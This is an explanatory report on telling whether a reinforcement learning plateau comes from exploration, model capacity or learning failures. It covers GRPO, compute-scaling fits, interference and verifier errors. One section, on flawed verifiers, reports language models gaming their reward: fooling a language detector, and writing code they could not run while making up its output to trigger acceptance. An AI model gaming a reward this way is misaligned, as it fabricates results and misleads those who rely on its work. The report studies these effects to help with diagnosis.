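# How to tell whether a reinforcement learning plateau comes from exploration or from model capacity

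## Why reinforcement learning stops improving

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. The program acts, receives a numerical score for the outcome, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher scores more likely. Engineers have used it to train programs that play Go and Atari games, to control robots and, more recently, to improve the reasoning of large language models.

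Reinforcement learning often reaches a plateau, where performance stops improving although training continues. The cause is hard to identify from the flat curve alone. The agent may never try the behaviour that would score higher, or it may try it occasionally but fail to learn from it. The agent's model may also be unable to learn the behaviour, even from good examples. Each of these problems needs a different remedy.

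### The basic terms

The learning program is the agent, and whatever it interacts with is its environment. At each step the agent observes the state of the environment, picks an action and receives a reward, which may well be zero. The agent's policy is its rule for picking actions. *Deep Exploration via Randomized Value Functions* (Osband, Van Roy and colleagues, 2017) defines a policy as a mapping from states to probabilities over actions, so a policy can be partly random. In deep reinforcement learning, a neural network represents the policy, and learning means changing the network's weights.

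A rollout, also called an episode or a trajectory in older work, is one complete attempt at a task by the current policy. The return is the sum of the rewards over a rollout, often with a discount that makes later rewards count for less. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return.

Exploration means trying actions whose results the agent does not yet know. It matters because the agent learns only from what it has done. The most common methods add noise to the agent's choices, so it usually takes the action that currently looks best but sometimes takes a random one. A run is exploration-bound when the agent rarely or never produces the behaviour that would earn more reward.

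Credit assignment means working out which of an agent's actions caused its reward. *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) traces the problem to Marvin Minsky, who asked in 1961 how to divide credit for a success among the many decisions behind it. Rewards usually come late and carry little information about their causes, so it is hard to tell whether a good result came from the agent's decisions or from luck.

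### Language models and GRPO

The same vocabulary applies to language models. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat the prompt as the state and the model's whole response as the action. The policy is the set of probabilities the model gives to possible responses. In the older form of this training, the reward came from a second model trained to predict human preferences. *Tulu 3* (2024) replaced that model with a program that checks whether the answer is right, and introduced the name reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). RLVR suits mathematics and coding, where a program can check answers. The reward is often just 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Liu and colleagues point out that this makes the reward less noisy, but successes may be rare, so the main difficulty becomes exploring a very large space of responses.

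A widely used algorithm for RLVR is group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. Its predecessor, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains an extra network to predict how much reward to expect, and then asks whether a response did better or worse than the prediction. That extra network is typically about as large as the policy itself. GRPO does without it. The algorithm samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares them with one another. If the rewards in the group are r₁ to r_G, the advantage of response i is

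Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r)) / std(r)

where std(r) is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. In the basic version, every token of response i (a token is a word or a piece of one) gets this same advantage. The update makes tokens with a positive advantage more probable and tokens with a negative one less probable.

If one response in a group of eight is correct, the mean reward is 0.125 and the standard deviation is about 0.33. The correct response then gets an advantage of about +2.65, and each of the seven wrong ones gets about −0.38. The update therefore raises the probability of the correct response much more strongly than it lowers the probability of any one wrong response.

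Now suppose all eight responses fail. Every reward is 0, so the mean, the standard deviation and every response's numerator are also 0. Implementations add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing zero by zero, as the version in *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice* (2026) does, so all eight advantages are exactly zero. The rewards from an all-fail group therefore contribute nothing to the gradient, the direction in which an update changes the weights. GRPO as first published also penalises the policy for drifting from a reference model. That penalty still applies to an all-fail group, but it carries no information about how to solve the task.

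How often a group contains no success depends on the success rate and the group size. If the policy solves a task 1% of the time, all eight attempts in a group of eight fail with probability 0.99⁸, or about 92%. The other 8% is the task's pass@8, the probability that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. At a success rate of 0.1%, more than 99% of groups are all-fail. Larger groups are less likely to be all-fail, but they take more compute. *DeepSeekMath* used 64 responses per question, and at that size a task with a 1% success rate still produces an all-fail group about 53% of the time.

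Even the groups that contain a success provide little training signal at these rates, because nearly all of them contain exactly one. According to *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, the gradient then depends on one or two lucky rollouts, and its signal-to-noise ratio is lowest when success rates are near zero.

Groups in which every response is correct give no gradient either, because their rewards are also identical. *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training* (2026) uses the term "zero-variance prompts" for both cases. The difference between them matters a lot when diagnosing a plateau, because an all-correct group means the agent has nothing left to learn from that prompt. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) describes how a fixed budget of eight rollouts per question wastes rollouts on hard questions, which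 yield no correct ones, and on easy questions, which need fewer.

Some evidence links all-fail groups to worse results in practice. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) found a correlation of −0.86, across training checkpoints, between the share of problems on which every rollout failed and a relative test score. That correlation is strong, but a weaker model also fails more groups, so it doesn't show how much of the damage came from the missing gradient. An all-fail group of eight rollouts also can't be used to distinguish a task that the policy solves once in a thousand attempts from one that the model could never learn.

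### Three small plateaus

Toy cases make the possible causes easier to see, because in a toy case the cause is known.

Suppose an agent must open a lock by making the right sequence of 20 presses, each on one of two buttons. It gets a reward of 1 if the lock opens and 0 otherwise. A table with only 20 entries could store the solution, but random pressing opens the lock on average once in 2²⁰ = 1,048,576 tries, and every rollout earns zero until that happens. If the lock clicked after each correct press, the agent would make at most one wrong guess per step.

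The lock is similar to, but simpler than, an example from Osband and colleagues, in which a diver descends through a grid, moving left or right at each step, and reaches a chest only by moving right every time. With N steps, random play reaches the chest with probability (1/2)^N, so at 50 steps the expected wait is about a quadrillion episodes. Their version also gives a small penalty for each move to the right, so an agent that follows its early rewards learns to steer away from the chest. Yet the task is easy, because the diver can see where each move leads. An agent that moves right wherever it knows which action does so, and guesses elsewhere, learns the best policy within N episodes. The plateau comes from the way the agent explores, and a larger network would not fix it.

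A plateau can also come from too little model capacity. Suppose an agent sees two switches and should act only when exactly one is on, a rule called exclusive or (XOR). A linear policy multiplies the switch values (0 or 1) by weights w₁ and w₂, adds a constant b, and acts if the total is above zero. To stay still when both switches are off, it needs b ≤ 0. To act when either switch is on alone, it needs w₁ + b > 0 and w₂ + b > 0. Adding these gives w₁ + w₂ + 2b > 0, and since b ≤ 0, w₁ + w₂ + b must also be above zero. The policy therefore acts when both switches are on, which is wrong. No choice of weights and constant gets more than three of the four cases right.

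This agent has no trouble exploring. It meets all four situations within a few tries, and a random action is right half the time. It still stops at 75%, and would stop there even with a perfect teacher. It is capacity-bound, meaning the model cannot represent or learn the better behaviour even from good examples. A small network with one hidden layer would remove the limit.

The last case is a long task with a single reward at the end. Suppose the agent makes 100 two-way choices, and only the first determines whether it succeeds. Pignatelli and colleagues use a small example of this kind to build intuition about credit assignment. Random play succeeds half the time, so good rollouts are plentiful, and the right policy is simple. But basic GRPO gives every step of a successful rollout the same credit, so it reinforces 99 irrelevant choices along with the first. The effects of reinforcing irrelevant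 choices cancel over enough rollouts, but not within any one update, and they disturb the weights that govern the first choice because a single network makes all 100. Progress can be slow enough to look like a plateau. A learner that compared the choices in each rollout with its outcome would need only about twenty rollouts to see that the first choice determines success. After twenty, the chance that any of the other 99 choices lines up with the outcomes by luck is roughly one in five thousand.

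### Splitting the shortfall into parts

Researchers disagree about which of these problems is most common. Liu and colleagues consider exploration the main problem in RLVR. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), a survey of reinforcement learning for language models, calls credit assignment the core bottleneck and expects it to worsen as rollouts become more complex. In *Is Exploration or Optimization the Problem for Deep Reinforcement Learning?*, Berseth (2025) blames the failure to learn from good experience, after experiments mostly with games and simulated robots. All three could be right about their own settings, so a general answer doesn't help much with a particular run.

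Berseth also offers the closest existing way to separate the causes of a plateau. He compares the agent to a person learning to build good houses, who may fail because he never finds a good design, or because he finds one but cannot build it again. The analogy does not separately cover a builder who could not learn the design from any teacher. The three-part breakdown below adds that case. It is this report's own, not a standard formula.

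Total shortfall = capacity gap + exploration gap + learning gap, where

- the capacity gap is the best possible return minus the best return the model can learn;
- the exploration gap is the best return the model can learn minus the best that a perfect learner could extract from the experience gathered so far;
- the learning gap is what that perfect learner could extract minus current performance.

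The "perfect learner" has the same model and starting weights as the real one and differs only in making no mistakes when it learns from the data. If it didn't share the model and starting weights, it might outperform the model's own ceiling, and the exploration gap could turn negative. The total is what reinforcement learning theorists call regret, taken over one episode.

Suppose the best possible return is 1.0, the model could learn to score 0.9, a perfect learner could score 0.5 from the experience collected so far, and the agent now scores 0.4. The total shortfall of 0.6 consists of a capacity gap of 0.1, an exploration gap of 0.4 and a learning gap of 0.1. Most of the missing return would therefore come from behaviour the agent has not yet tried. Better use of the existing data would raise the score to 0.5 at most, and a model with a higher ceiling, trained on the same data, might gain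 nothing.

The same sums for the toy cases put each shortfall in a single place:

| Case | Best possible | Best the model can learn | Best from the experience so far | Current | Where the shortfall lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20-step lock, not yet opened | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0 | about 0 | exploration gap |
| XOR rule with a linear policy | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | capacity gap |
| 100 choices, only the first matters | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | about 0.5 | learning gap |

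Real runs are rarely this clear. Current performance is easy to measure, and the best possible return is often known, for example when a program marks answers right or wrong. The two quantities in between are hypothetical, but experiments can bound them, sometimes only loosely.

The learning gap covers two kinds of failure. One is faulty credit assignment, where the update reinforces the wrong actions. The other is optimisation failure, where the model could represent the better behaviour but its updates fail to reach it from the experience available. This can happen because the step size is wrong or because the network has lost some of its ability to learn during training, which researchers call plasticity loss. In both cases, the model fails to learn from good rollouts, and telling the two apart takes a further experiment.

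The gaps also interact, because a stronger model usually explores better. If a larger language model raises the success rate on a task from 0.1% to 1%, the share of eight-rollout groups with at least one success rises from about 0.8% to nearly 8%, and training may start to improve rapidly. The smaller model might have learned the task just as well from the same successes, so the larger model's progress past the plateau does not show that the smaller one was limited by capacity.

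Fixing one problem can make another worse. When Berseth added a bonus that rewards agents for reaching unfamiliar states, returns improved, but the gap between the agents' best experience and their average performance grew because they found better behaviour faster than they learned to repeat it. The three numbers describe one run at one moment, so anyone who fixes the problem behind the largest should expect to measure again.

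### What a wrong diagnosis wastes

A team that mistakes an exploration problem for a capacity problem may pay for a larger model and a new training run without ending the plateau. If the team instead accepts the plateau as the model's limit, it gives up on an ability that the model could have learned from a handful of examples.

The reverse mistake is to spend money on more rollouts when the model lacks capacity. With more samples and exploration bonuses, the linear XOR agent only sees the same four situations again, so it stays at 75%.

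If the plateau comes from the learning gap, more exploration produces more successes that the learner fails to learn from. In Berseth's terms, the builder looks for new designs when he still can't rebuild the good one he has. If the plateau comes from exploration, work on the learning side doesn't help. Under the GRPO formula, when every attempt in a group fails, the advantages are all zero, so tuning the step size doesn't change what the model learns from that group.

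## Checking that the plateau is real

Some learning curves flatten for reasons other than exploration or capacity. The run may still be improving, but too slowly to notice. Learning one part of the task may be temporarily slowing progress on another. The reward may also be wrong, so the score no longer measures what the designers wanted. These explanations take less work to check than the causes in the last section, so it makes sense to check them first.

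### Flat or only slow

Most training runs gain quickly at first and then more and more slowly, so the end of almost any curve looks flat. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, tried to tell slow runs from finished ones by fitting an S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, to the results so far:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^B)

- C is the compute spent so far, in GPU-hours, and R(C) is the pass rate at that point, meaning the share of attempts that are correct.
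- R₀ is the pass rate at the start.
- A is the asymptote, the pass rate that the run would approach with unlimited compute.
- C_mid is the compute at which the run has made half of its total gain.
- B sets how steeply the curve climbs. A higher B means that the run gets close to A sooner after passing C_mid.

If R₀ = 0.20, A = 0.60, B = 1 and C_mid = 1,000 GPU-hours, the denominator at 1,000 hours is 2, so the run has made half of its possible gain of 0.40 and scores 0.40. At 10,000 hours the denominator is 1.1 and the score is 0.564. At 100,000 hours the score is 0.596. The last 90,000 hours add about 0.03 to the score, compared with 0.20 from the first 1,000.

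At 10,000 hours, this run is still 0.036 short of its asymptote, but it will probably look like a plateau. Over the previous 1,000 hours the score rose from 0.560 to 0.564. If each evaluation consists of 16,000 attempts, sampling alone gives a standard error of up to 0.004, so the rise is no bigger than the noise. With B = 0.5 instead of 1, the run would take 100,000 hours to reach 0.564, and its curve would look flat while much further from the asymptote. Plotting the score against the logarithm of compute makes this slow progress easier to see.

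The evidence for the law comes from more than 400,000 GPU-hours of training, mostly of an 8-billion-parameter language model on mathematics problems. Every 100 steps, Khatri and colleagues measured the model's pass rate on 1,000 held-out problems, with 16 attempts at each. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours out of the fit because the score climbs too fast for the law during that period. In their longer experiments, they fitted the curve to the first half of a run to predict the second half. In the longest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely matched the results up to 100,000. The sigmoid gave an asymptote of 0.645 for that run, which leveled off near 0.65, while a power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave 1.0.

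Several training choices moved A:

- Changing the loss, the formula that turns advantages into an update, raised it by a large margin.
- Larger batches raised it, although small batches often looked better early on.
- Letting the model write up to 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but raised the final level.
- A larger model had a much higher asymptote.
- Computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision raised it from 0.52 to 0.61. One piece of software generates the rollouts and another computes the updates, and small rounding differences between them distort the training signal.

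Other choices, such as how to normalise advantages or average the loss, mostly changed how fast the run approached A. But the two groups overlap, because a choice's effect depends on the rest of the recipe. When the team combined its best choices into one recipe and then reversed them one at a time, most of the reversals barely changed A, including reversing the precision fix on the 8-billion-parameter model.

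In the precision result, the same model, training on the same problems, was headed for 0.52 under one recipe and 0.61 under another. A team with only the first run might have concluded that the model was capacity-bound at 0.52, which would have been wrong by at least 0.09. A is the ceiling of a recipe, and it depends on many things besides model size, so it does not by itself measure the model's capacity. In the last section's breakdown, a level that a run has actually reached is a lower bound on the best that the model can learn, but it gives no upper bound.

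### How far to trust the fitted ceiling

The asymptote is also hard to estimate from a short run. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the sigmoid with a log-linear law, under which each doubling of compute adds the same amount and there is no ceiling. They trained a 14-billion-parameter model with GRPO, once on mathematics alone and once on mathematics and code, and fitted both laws to the first 200 steps. Both fitted almost perfectly, so the team could not have used the quality of the fits to predict which law each run would follow. When they continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute, the mathematics run stayed closer to the log-linear law and the mixed run levelled off as the sigmoid predicted.

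The earlier worked example shows why. Suppose the true curve is the sigmoid above, and someone fits a straight line (against log compute) to the results at 500, 1,000 and 2,000 GPU-hours:

| GPU-hours | Sigmoid with A = 0.60 | Log-linear law |
|---|---|---|
| 500 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 1,000 | 0.400 | 0.400 |
| 2,000 | 0.467 | 0.467 |
| 4,000 | 0.520 | 0.533 |
| 8,000 | 0.556 | 0.600 |
| 16,000 | 0.576 | 0.667 |

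The two laws agree exactly on the data used for the fit. They differ by 0.013 after one more doubling, which noise can easily hide, and by 0.09 after three doublings.

Cheng and colleagues also found that predictions held up well on mathematics benchmarks and less well on coding and planning. Khatri's team used an easier test, with held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026), which also reports that pretraining loss predicts results after reinforcement learning, had enough data to fit the sigmoid reliably at only one model size, 20 million parameters. *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance* (2026) reports more stable fits, with an asymptote that varied by 1.1% when half of the data points were dropped at random. Even so, a fitted curve can supplement long runs but not replace them, because nobody can observe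 a true asymptote.

A reasonable procedure is to fit the curve to the first half of the run and see whether the second half follows it. If the scores follow the curve and it is still rising, the run is slow and may only need more compute. If the scores fall clearly below the curve, something went wrong partway through. If they follow it and the current score is close to the asymptote A, the recipe has probably reached its limit. Extending the run to two or four times its current length gives better evidence than any fit, if the budget allows it.

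In games and simulated worlds, the average return may also be a poor measure of progress. Zheng, Lyle and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Reinforcement Learning Scaling Laws*, trained agents in Starpilot, a shooting game, and Craftax, a survival game. In Craftax, the average return did not follow a simple law of compute. The size of a game's rewards is partly arbitrary, so an agent can improve a lot while its return hardly changes. The team got much better predictions from Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. They treated each of 1,024 test levels as a match between two agents, won by whichever got the higher return. The forecasts were still somewhat too optimistic when the team increased compute a hundredfold. Anyone with a flat return curve can use the same method to compare the current agent with an older copy. If the current agent wins clearly more than half of the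 levels, it is still improving.

### Plateaus that end by themselves

A run can also stall because the agent is learning one thing at a time. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) showed that this happens when two conditions hold together. The first is that improving at one part of the task makes the agent worse at another, which is common when one neural network handles both. The second is that the agent learns more slowly where it performs badly, which is normal in reinforcement learning because the agent learns from its own successes.

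Their smallest example has two situations and two actions, with a different action correct in each. Let J₁ and J₂ be the probabilities that the agent acts correctly in the first and second situation. The policy has one shared parameter, a general preference for one action over the other, so strengthening the right habit in one situation weakens it in the other. With very small steps, J₂ changes at the rate

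2[J₂(1 − J₂)]² − J₁(1 − J₁) · J₂(1 − J₂)

The first term is what the agent learns from its successes in the second situation, and the second term is the damage done by learning in the first. If J₁ is 0.5 and J₂ is 0.05, then J₁ rises at a rate of 0.113 while J₂ falls at 0.007. J₂ starts to recover only when the agent has nearly mastered the first situation. By then J₂ is even lower, so successes in the second situation are rare and learning there is very slow. Meanwhile the total score stays at about half its maximum. With eight situations, the agent went through several such plateaus, and each lasted exponentially longer than the one before.

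This kind of plateau is easy to mistake for a lack of capacity, even though the network in the example can represent the perfect policy. When Schaul and colleagues trained that network directly on the correct answers, the plateaus disappeared. They also disappeared when each situation had its own network, or when the agent learned from random actions instead of its own choices.

Zheng and colleagues saw something similar in Craftax. Their agents first learned to fight enemies, then stopped fighting as they learned to find the entrance to the dungeon. Fighting earns rewards, but an agent doesn't need it to leave the first level. During the switch, a smaller model overtook a larger one. The larger model led at 10¹⁴ floating-point operations of training, trailed at 3 × 10¹⁴ and led again at 10¹⁵. The researchers suggest that the agents were reusing capacity freed by the forgotten skill, which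 removed the advantage of size, while the smaller model saw more data for the same compute. This is a conjecture, but the success rates for the two skills fit it. Anyone who compared the two sizes only at 3 × 10¹⁴ operations would have wrongly concluded that a larger model doesn't help.

Language models show the effect too. In *POPE* (2026), a model learned a hard problem much more slowly when training also included an easy, unrelated problem. The model earned reward on the easy problem early, while its progress on the hard one stalled. Adding an easy problem closely related to the hard one helped slightly.

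Such a plateau may not end. The 2019 example assumes exact average updates, so even a tiny success rate produces a little progress. Real training uses a limited number of rollouts, so if interference pushes a task's success rate low enough, nearly every group is an all-fail group and the task provides almost no learning signal. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) describes this kind of decline in RLVR. Most of the learning signal often came from problems the base model already solved, and correct solutions to other problems became less likely as training went on.

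Splitting the total score by task or skill shows whether every part is flat or one skill is rising while another falls. In the second case, training on the stalled task alone, as in *POPE*, shows whether the other tasks in the mixture were holding it back.

### Whether the reward is right

In RLVR, the verifier, the program that marks the answers, can reject correct answers (false negatives) or accept incorrect ones (false positives). How much these mistakes matter depends on whether they follow a pattern.

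Random verifier mistakes are fairly harmless. Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, analysed GRPO with a verifier that makes errors at fixed rates. In their analysis, the outcome depends on the chance of accepting a correct answer minus the chance of accepting an incorrect one. A verifier that accepts 80% of correct answers and 30% of incorrect ones has a difference of 0.5, and training with it reaches the same final result as training with a perfect verifier, but takes longer. If the difference is zero, the model learns nothing, and if it is negative, the model gets worse. Experiments on Python coding with a 3-billion-parameter model showed the same turning point at zero.

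Real verifiers tend to make the same mistakes repeatedly, and a model can learn to exploit them. *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) trained two small language models on sums with decimals, using a verifier that was perfect except for one deliberately added flaw. With no flaw, the models went from solving about 20% of the sums to about 90%. The team tracked both the reward from the flawed verifier and the reward a perfect one would have given, and found three kinds of damage.

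The verifier's false negatives mostly delayed learning. When the verifier rejected correct answers written in a common mathematical format, the models stopped using the format and then learned normally. Even a verifier that rejected everything in English only slowed training. One model switched to Chinese, and the other found a way to fool the language detector.

False positives were worse. When the verifier accepted answers that were close but wrong, the models plateaued below the level they reached with a perfect verifier. By about step 50, the verifier was accepting nearly every wrong answer, so almost all rollouts earned full reward and the models had little left to learn from. A verifier that accepted any response containing the word "Certainly" also caused a plateau, while one that accepted any response containing "python" drove performance to almost zero. Responses with "Certainly"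 still worked through the sum, but with "python" the model wrote code it could not run and made up the output.

The verifier's initial error rate did not predict any of this. Accepting close answers on only one side of the correct value, such as those that were too high, caused fewer errors at first than accepting them on both sides, but it did more damage because it pushed the model to consistently overestimate or underestimate. A team therefore needs to measure its verifier's accuracy on the responses the model produces at the plateau, not only before training.

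The flaws were artificial and the task was simple, so the experiments show what verifier errors can do, but not how often they cause plateaus in practice. If the training reward is near its maximum while a trustworthy marker finds many wrong answers, the plateau comes from the reward. A perfect marker is usually too slow or expensive to use at every step, but that may not be necessary. Using one at every tenth step largely rescued the runs that had plateaued, but the collapsing run needed it at every second step.

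False negatives can prevent learning as well as delay it. Egashira and colleagues point out that if a verifier rejects every answer in some subject, the model has nothing there to learn from. In the training logs, this looks the same as a subject that is too hard for the model.

### What one team found behind its plateaus

Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues (2026) at the AI company Zyphra write in *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* that they could typically trace plateaus in a full-scale training run to prompts that were too easy, prompts that were effectively impossible with the number of rollouts they could run, or flaws in the verifier or data that made a shortcut easier than real reasoning. They are summarizing their experience, without counts or controlled comparisons, but the run had several stages and hundreds of different kinds of task.

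The question of exploration or capacity arises only for the impossible prompts, since the remedy for prompts that are too easy is to use harder ones. *RLVE* (2025) compared training on problems of fixed difficulty with training on problems that got harder as the model improved. Learning stalled on easy problems of fixed difficulty once they stopped providing a signal, and adjusting the difficulty prevented this. The Zyphra team used the same 400 adjustable tasks. They started each task at a difficulty where the model passed about half the time, raised the difficulty when more than 70% of a group succeeded, and lowered it when the whole group failed.

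Washbourne and colleagues add that verifier errors matter more as a model approaches the maximum score. Suppose a verifier misgrades 3% of correct answers and 3% of incorrect ones. When the model is right half the time, only 3% of the answers marked incorrect are actually correct. When the model is right 97% of the time, that share rises to half, which makes the training signal from failures unreliable. A plateau at 97% may therefore come from the verifier's errors.

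They also found that numerical mismatches between the software that generates rollouts and the software that trains on them tend to appear as slow learning or plateaus, and only sometimes as an obvious breakdown. This agrees with the increase from 0.52 to 0.61 that Khatri's team got by using higher precision.

### A short checklist

1. Plot the score against the logarithm of compute, fit a curve to the first half of the run and compare it with the second half.
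2. Repeat the run with different random seeds. Zheng and colleagues used 5 to 10 seeds for each setting and averaged the middle half of the results, so that one lucky or unlucky run could not decide the outcome. Three identical runs by Khatri and colleagues led them to allow a margin of 0.02 on A, so a smaller difference between two recipes means little.
3. Work out the evaluation noise. For n independent attempts at a pass rate of p, the standard error is about √(p(1 − p)/n). On a 30-question test with one attempt per question and a score of 50%, that is 9 percentage points. With 16 attempts per question it is at most 2.3.
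4. Look at more than one test. In the runs with small batches, scores on outside benchmarks stopped rising early while the score on held-out training problems kept improving.
5. Split the score by task, and look for skills that are falling while others rise.
6. Count the prompts that the model already solves every time. If they make up most of the training set, add harder ones. If the score is close to its maximum, check whether the remaining failures are real.
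7. Have a person or a stronger verifier re-mark a sample of recent responses, including both accepted and rejected ones.
8. Compare the probabilities that the rollout software and the training software give to the same tokens. They should be nearly identical.

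## What the training record shows about exploration

If a plateau remains after these checks, the easiest evidence to get about its cause is in the run's logs. Most training software records the return of every rollout, so a team can compare the agent's best rollouts with its average return. If the agent often scores well above its average, it has found good behaviour but failed to learn it, whereas if even its best rollouts are barely above average, it has found nothing better to learn from.

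### The best-experience gap

Berseth turned this comparison into a measurement. The best-experience gap, which he calls practical sub-optimality, is the difference between the best returns an agent has produced and the average return of its learned policy. He measures the best returns in three ways:

- **The best single rollout so far.** In a deterministic environment, where the same actions always have the same results, anyone can replay the actions from this rollout and get the same return.
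- **The average of the top 5% of all rollouts so far.** This is less sensitive to one freak result.
- **The average of the top 5% of recent rollouts.** This is a fairer standard, because an algorithm may no longer have access to its older experience.

For an agent that has produced 1,000 rollouts, the top 5% figure is the average return of the best 50. If that average is 200 points and the current policy averages 80, the gap is 120 points.

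A point is worth more in some games than in others, so to compare tasks Berseth divides the gap by the distance from the untrained policy to the best experience, and then averages over tasks:

normalised gap = average of (V_best − V_policy) / (V_best − V_start)

If the untrained policy in the example scored 20, the normalised gap is 120/180, or about 0.67. A value of 0 means the policy matches its best experience, and a value of 1 means it is no better than when it started.

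It helps to compute the gap with both the all-time top 5% and the recent top 5%. If an agent once played well and has since forgotten how, the all-time gap will be much larger than the recent one.

### Results in games and simulated robots

Berseth used four random seeds and trained agents with PPO and with deep Q-networks (DQN), an older algorithm that predicts each action's return and usually takes the action with the highest prediction. The tasks included MinAtar, a set of simplified Atari games; Atari-5, five full Atari games that represent the wider collection; Craftax; simulated robots such as HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner; and Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game in which random play almost never finds a reward.

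In HalfCheetah, which current algorithms handle well, there was almost no gap between the best experience and the learned policy. In most of the harder games the gap was large, with the best experience typically two to three times as good as the learned policy. On Atari-5 the normalised gap was about 0.68, so the policies had kept only about a third of the improvement achieved in their best rollouts. The all-time and recent versions of the gap were similar there, so the agents were still producing high returns regularly. In many of the games, further training didn't close the gap.

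Montezuma's Revenge is the most surprising case, because researchers usually treat it as a pure exploration problem. The policy's average return stayed near zero, but the agent produced a fair number of much better rollouts and did not learn from them.

DQN had a higher average return than PPO on Atari-5, but it left more of its recent good experience unused. Berseth concludes that better exploration would help PPO more than DQN.

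Berseth then tried two common remedies, the exploration bonus mentioned earlier and a larger network. The bonus, random network distillation (RND), adds reward in states where a small prediction network makes large errors, a sign that the agent has rarely been there. He tested it in Montezuma's Revenge, Space Invaders and Craftax, and it raised returns but widened the gap. The gap also grew when an 18-layer network replaced the usual small one in two Atari games, and in HalfCheetah it grew with depth across six networks of 4 to 256 layers.

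The score can improve even as the gap widens after RND, so the wider gap isn't necessarily the bad sign Berseth takes it to be. If a bonus raises the policy's average return from 100 to 150 and the return of its best experience from 200 to 400, the gap grows from 100 to 250. An agent that seeks novelty also varies its behaviour more, which raises its best returns relative to its average even if it learns just as well.

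If a team suspects a capacity problem and tries a bigger model without seeing any improvement, capacity may still be the original cause. Berseth's experiments suggest that the bigger model may be harder to train.

### How much of the gap is luck

When returns vary, the top 5% average more than the full set, even if the agent has nothing left to learn. Suppose a policy is already optimal and its returns vary only because the game is random. If the returns are normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 30, the top 5% average about 162. The gap is 62 points, or 0.38 when normalised with an untrained score of zero.

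Game scores often have a longer upper tail than a normal distribution, which makes the problem worse. If the returns follow an exponential distribution with mean 100, the top 5% average about 400. The normalised gap is then 0.75, higher than the 0.68 on Atari-5, even though the policy has nothing left to learn. Using the best single rollout is also a problem because its return keeps rising as the record gets longer. In the normal example, it averages about 197 after 1,000 rollouts and 216 after 10,000.

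Berseth recognises that the gap may be an overestimate, since a high return can come from random events in the game. To rule this out, he trained DQN on deterministic versions of two MinAtar games, Space Invaders and Breakout, and replayed the best action sequence each agent had found. The replayed sequence scored above the top 5% of rollouts, which scored above the policy. In these two games, the agent had produced better behaviour that it could have repeated but failed to learn.

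That answers the objection for those two games, but the Atari-5 figure has no similar check and no estimate of how large a gap luck alone would produce. A fixed sequence of button presses is also a weaker achievement than a policy, because it works from one starting point and may fail as soon as anything changes. In HalfCheetah, which was not deterministic, Berseth found that replaying the best sequence gave a poor estimate of the best performance.

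The agent's own exploration can also cause part of the gap. DQN occasionally takes a random action, and one bad move can ruin a good rollout. When Berseth removed this randomness in MinAtar Breakout, the policy performed nearly as well as the top 5% of its experience. It had learned much of the good behaviour, but its average return during training didn't show this.

A team can estimate how much luck affects returns in its own task by freezing the policy, turning off random exploration if the policy still works without it, and running it several hundred times. The remaining variation comes mostly from the environment. If the top 5% of these returns match the recent top 5% from training, luck explains the best-experience gap. If the top training returns are clearly higher, the agent has found something by chance that its policy doesn't yet do.

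### The same gap from different causes

Even without luck, the gap doesn't correspond exactly to the three causes of a plateau, because the best experience only approximates what the perfect learner in the earlier breakdown could achieve. It may be too high, since the model may be unable to represent a policy that does so well every time, or too low, since a perfect learner could combine the good parts of several mediocre rollouts.

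The table gives the expected results for the toy cases from a record of 10,000 rollouts, with the lock changed so that the agent opens it once in 1,000 tries.

| Case | Average | Top 5% | Best single | True cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best possible policy in a random game | 100 | 162 | about 216 | nothing to fix |
| Lock that opens once in 1,000 rollouts | 0.001 | 0.02 | 1 | exploration |
| 100 choices, only the first matters | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | learning |
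| XOR rule, linear policy, one situation per rollout | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | capacity |
| XOR rule, linear policy, 100 situations per rollout | 0.75 | 0.84 | about 0.90 | capacity |

The linear XOR agent has a clear gap of 0.25 when each rollout contains one situation, because three rollouts in four earn full reward. Anyone applying Berseth's rule would blame learning, although no learning algorithm could do better with that model. For the same agent and problem, the gap shrinks to 0.09 when each rollout contains 100 situations and the return is the share the agent gets right, because good and bad luck mostly cancel out.

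In the lock case, the best single rollout suggests a learning problem, while the top 5% of rollouts suggest an exploration problem. Both diagnoses are partly right, because the agent has succeeded about ten times, but too rarely to learn much. In RLVR, rewards are usually 0 or 1, so once a policy succeeds on 5% of its rollouts, its top 5% average a perfect score, and the gap between that score and its overall average is just its failure rate. Counting the successes on each prompt separately is more useful.

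A small gap is also ambiguous. It rules out a large store of good but unused rollouts. The agent may still be failing to find better behaviour, or it may have reached the limit of its model. Telling these apart requires training the model on a better solution to see whether it can learn it.

### Exploration that earns no reward

The best-experience gap measures exploration by returns, so it misses rollouts that gather useful information but earn low returns. For example, an agent that spends a rollout checking unfamiliar rooms may earn nothing but still learn where the treasure is.

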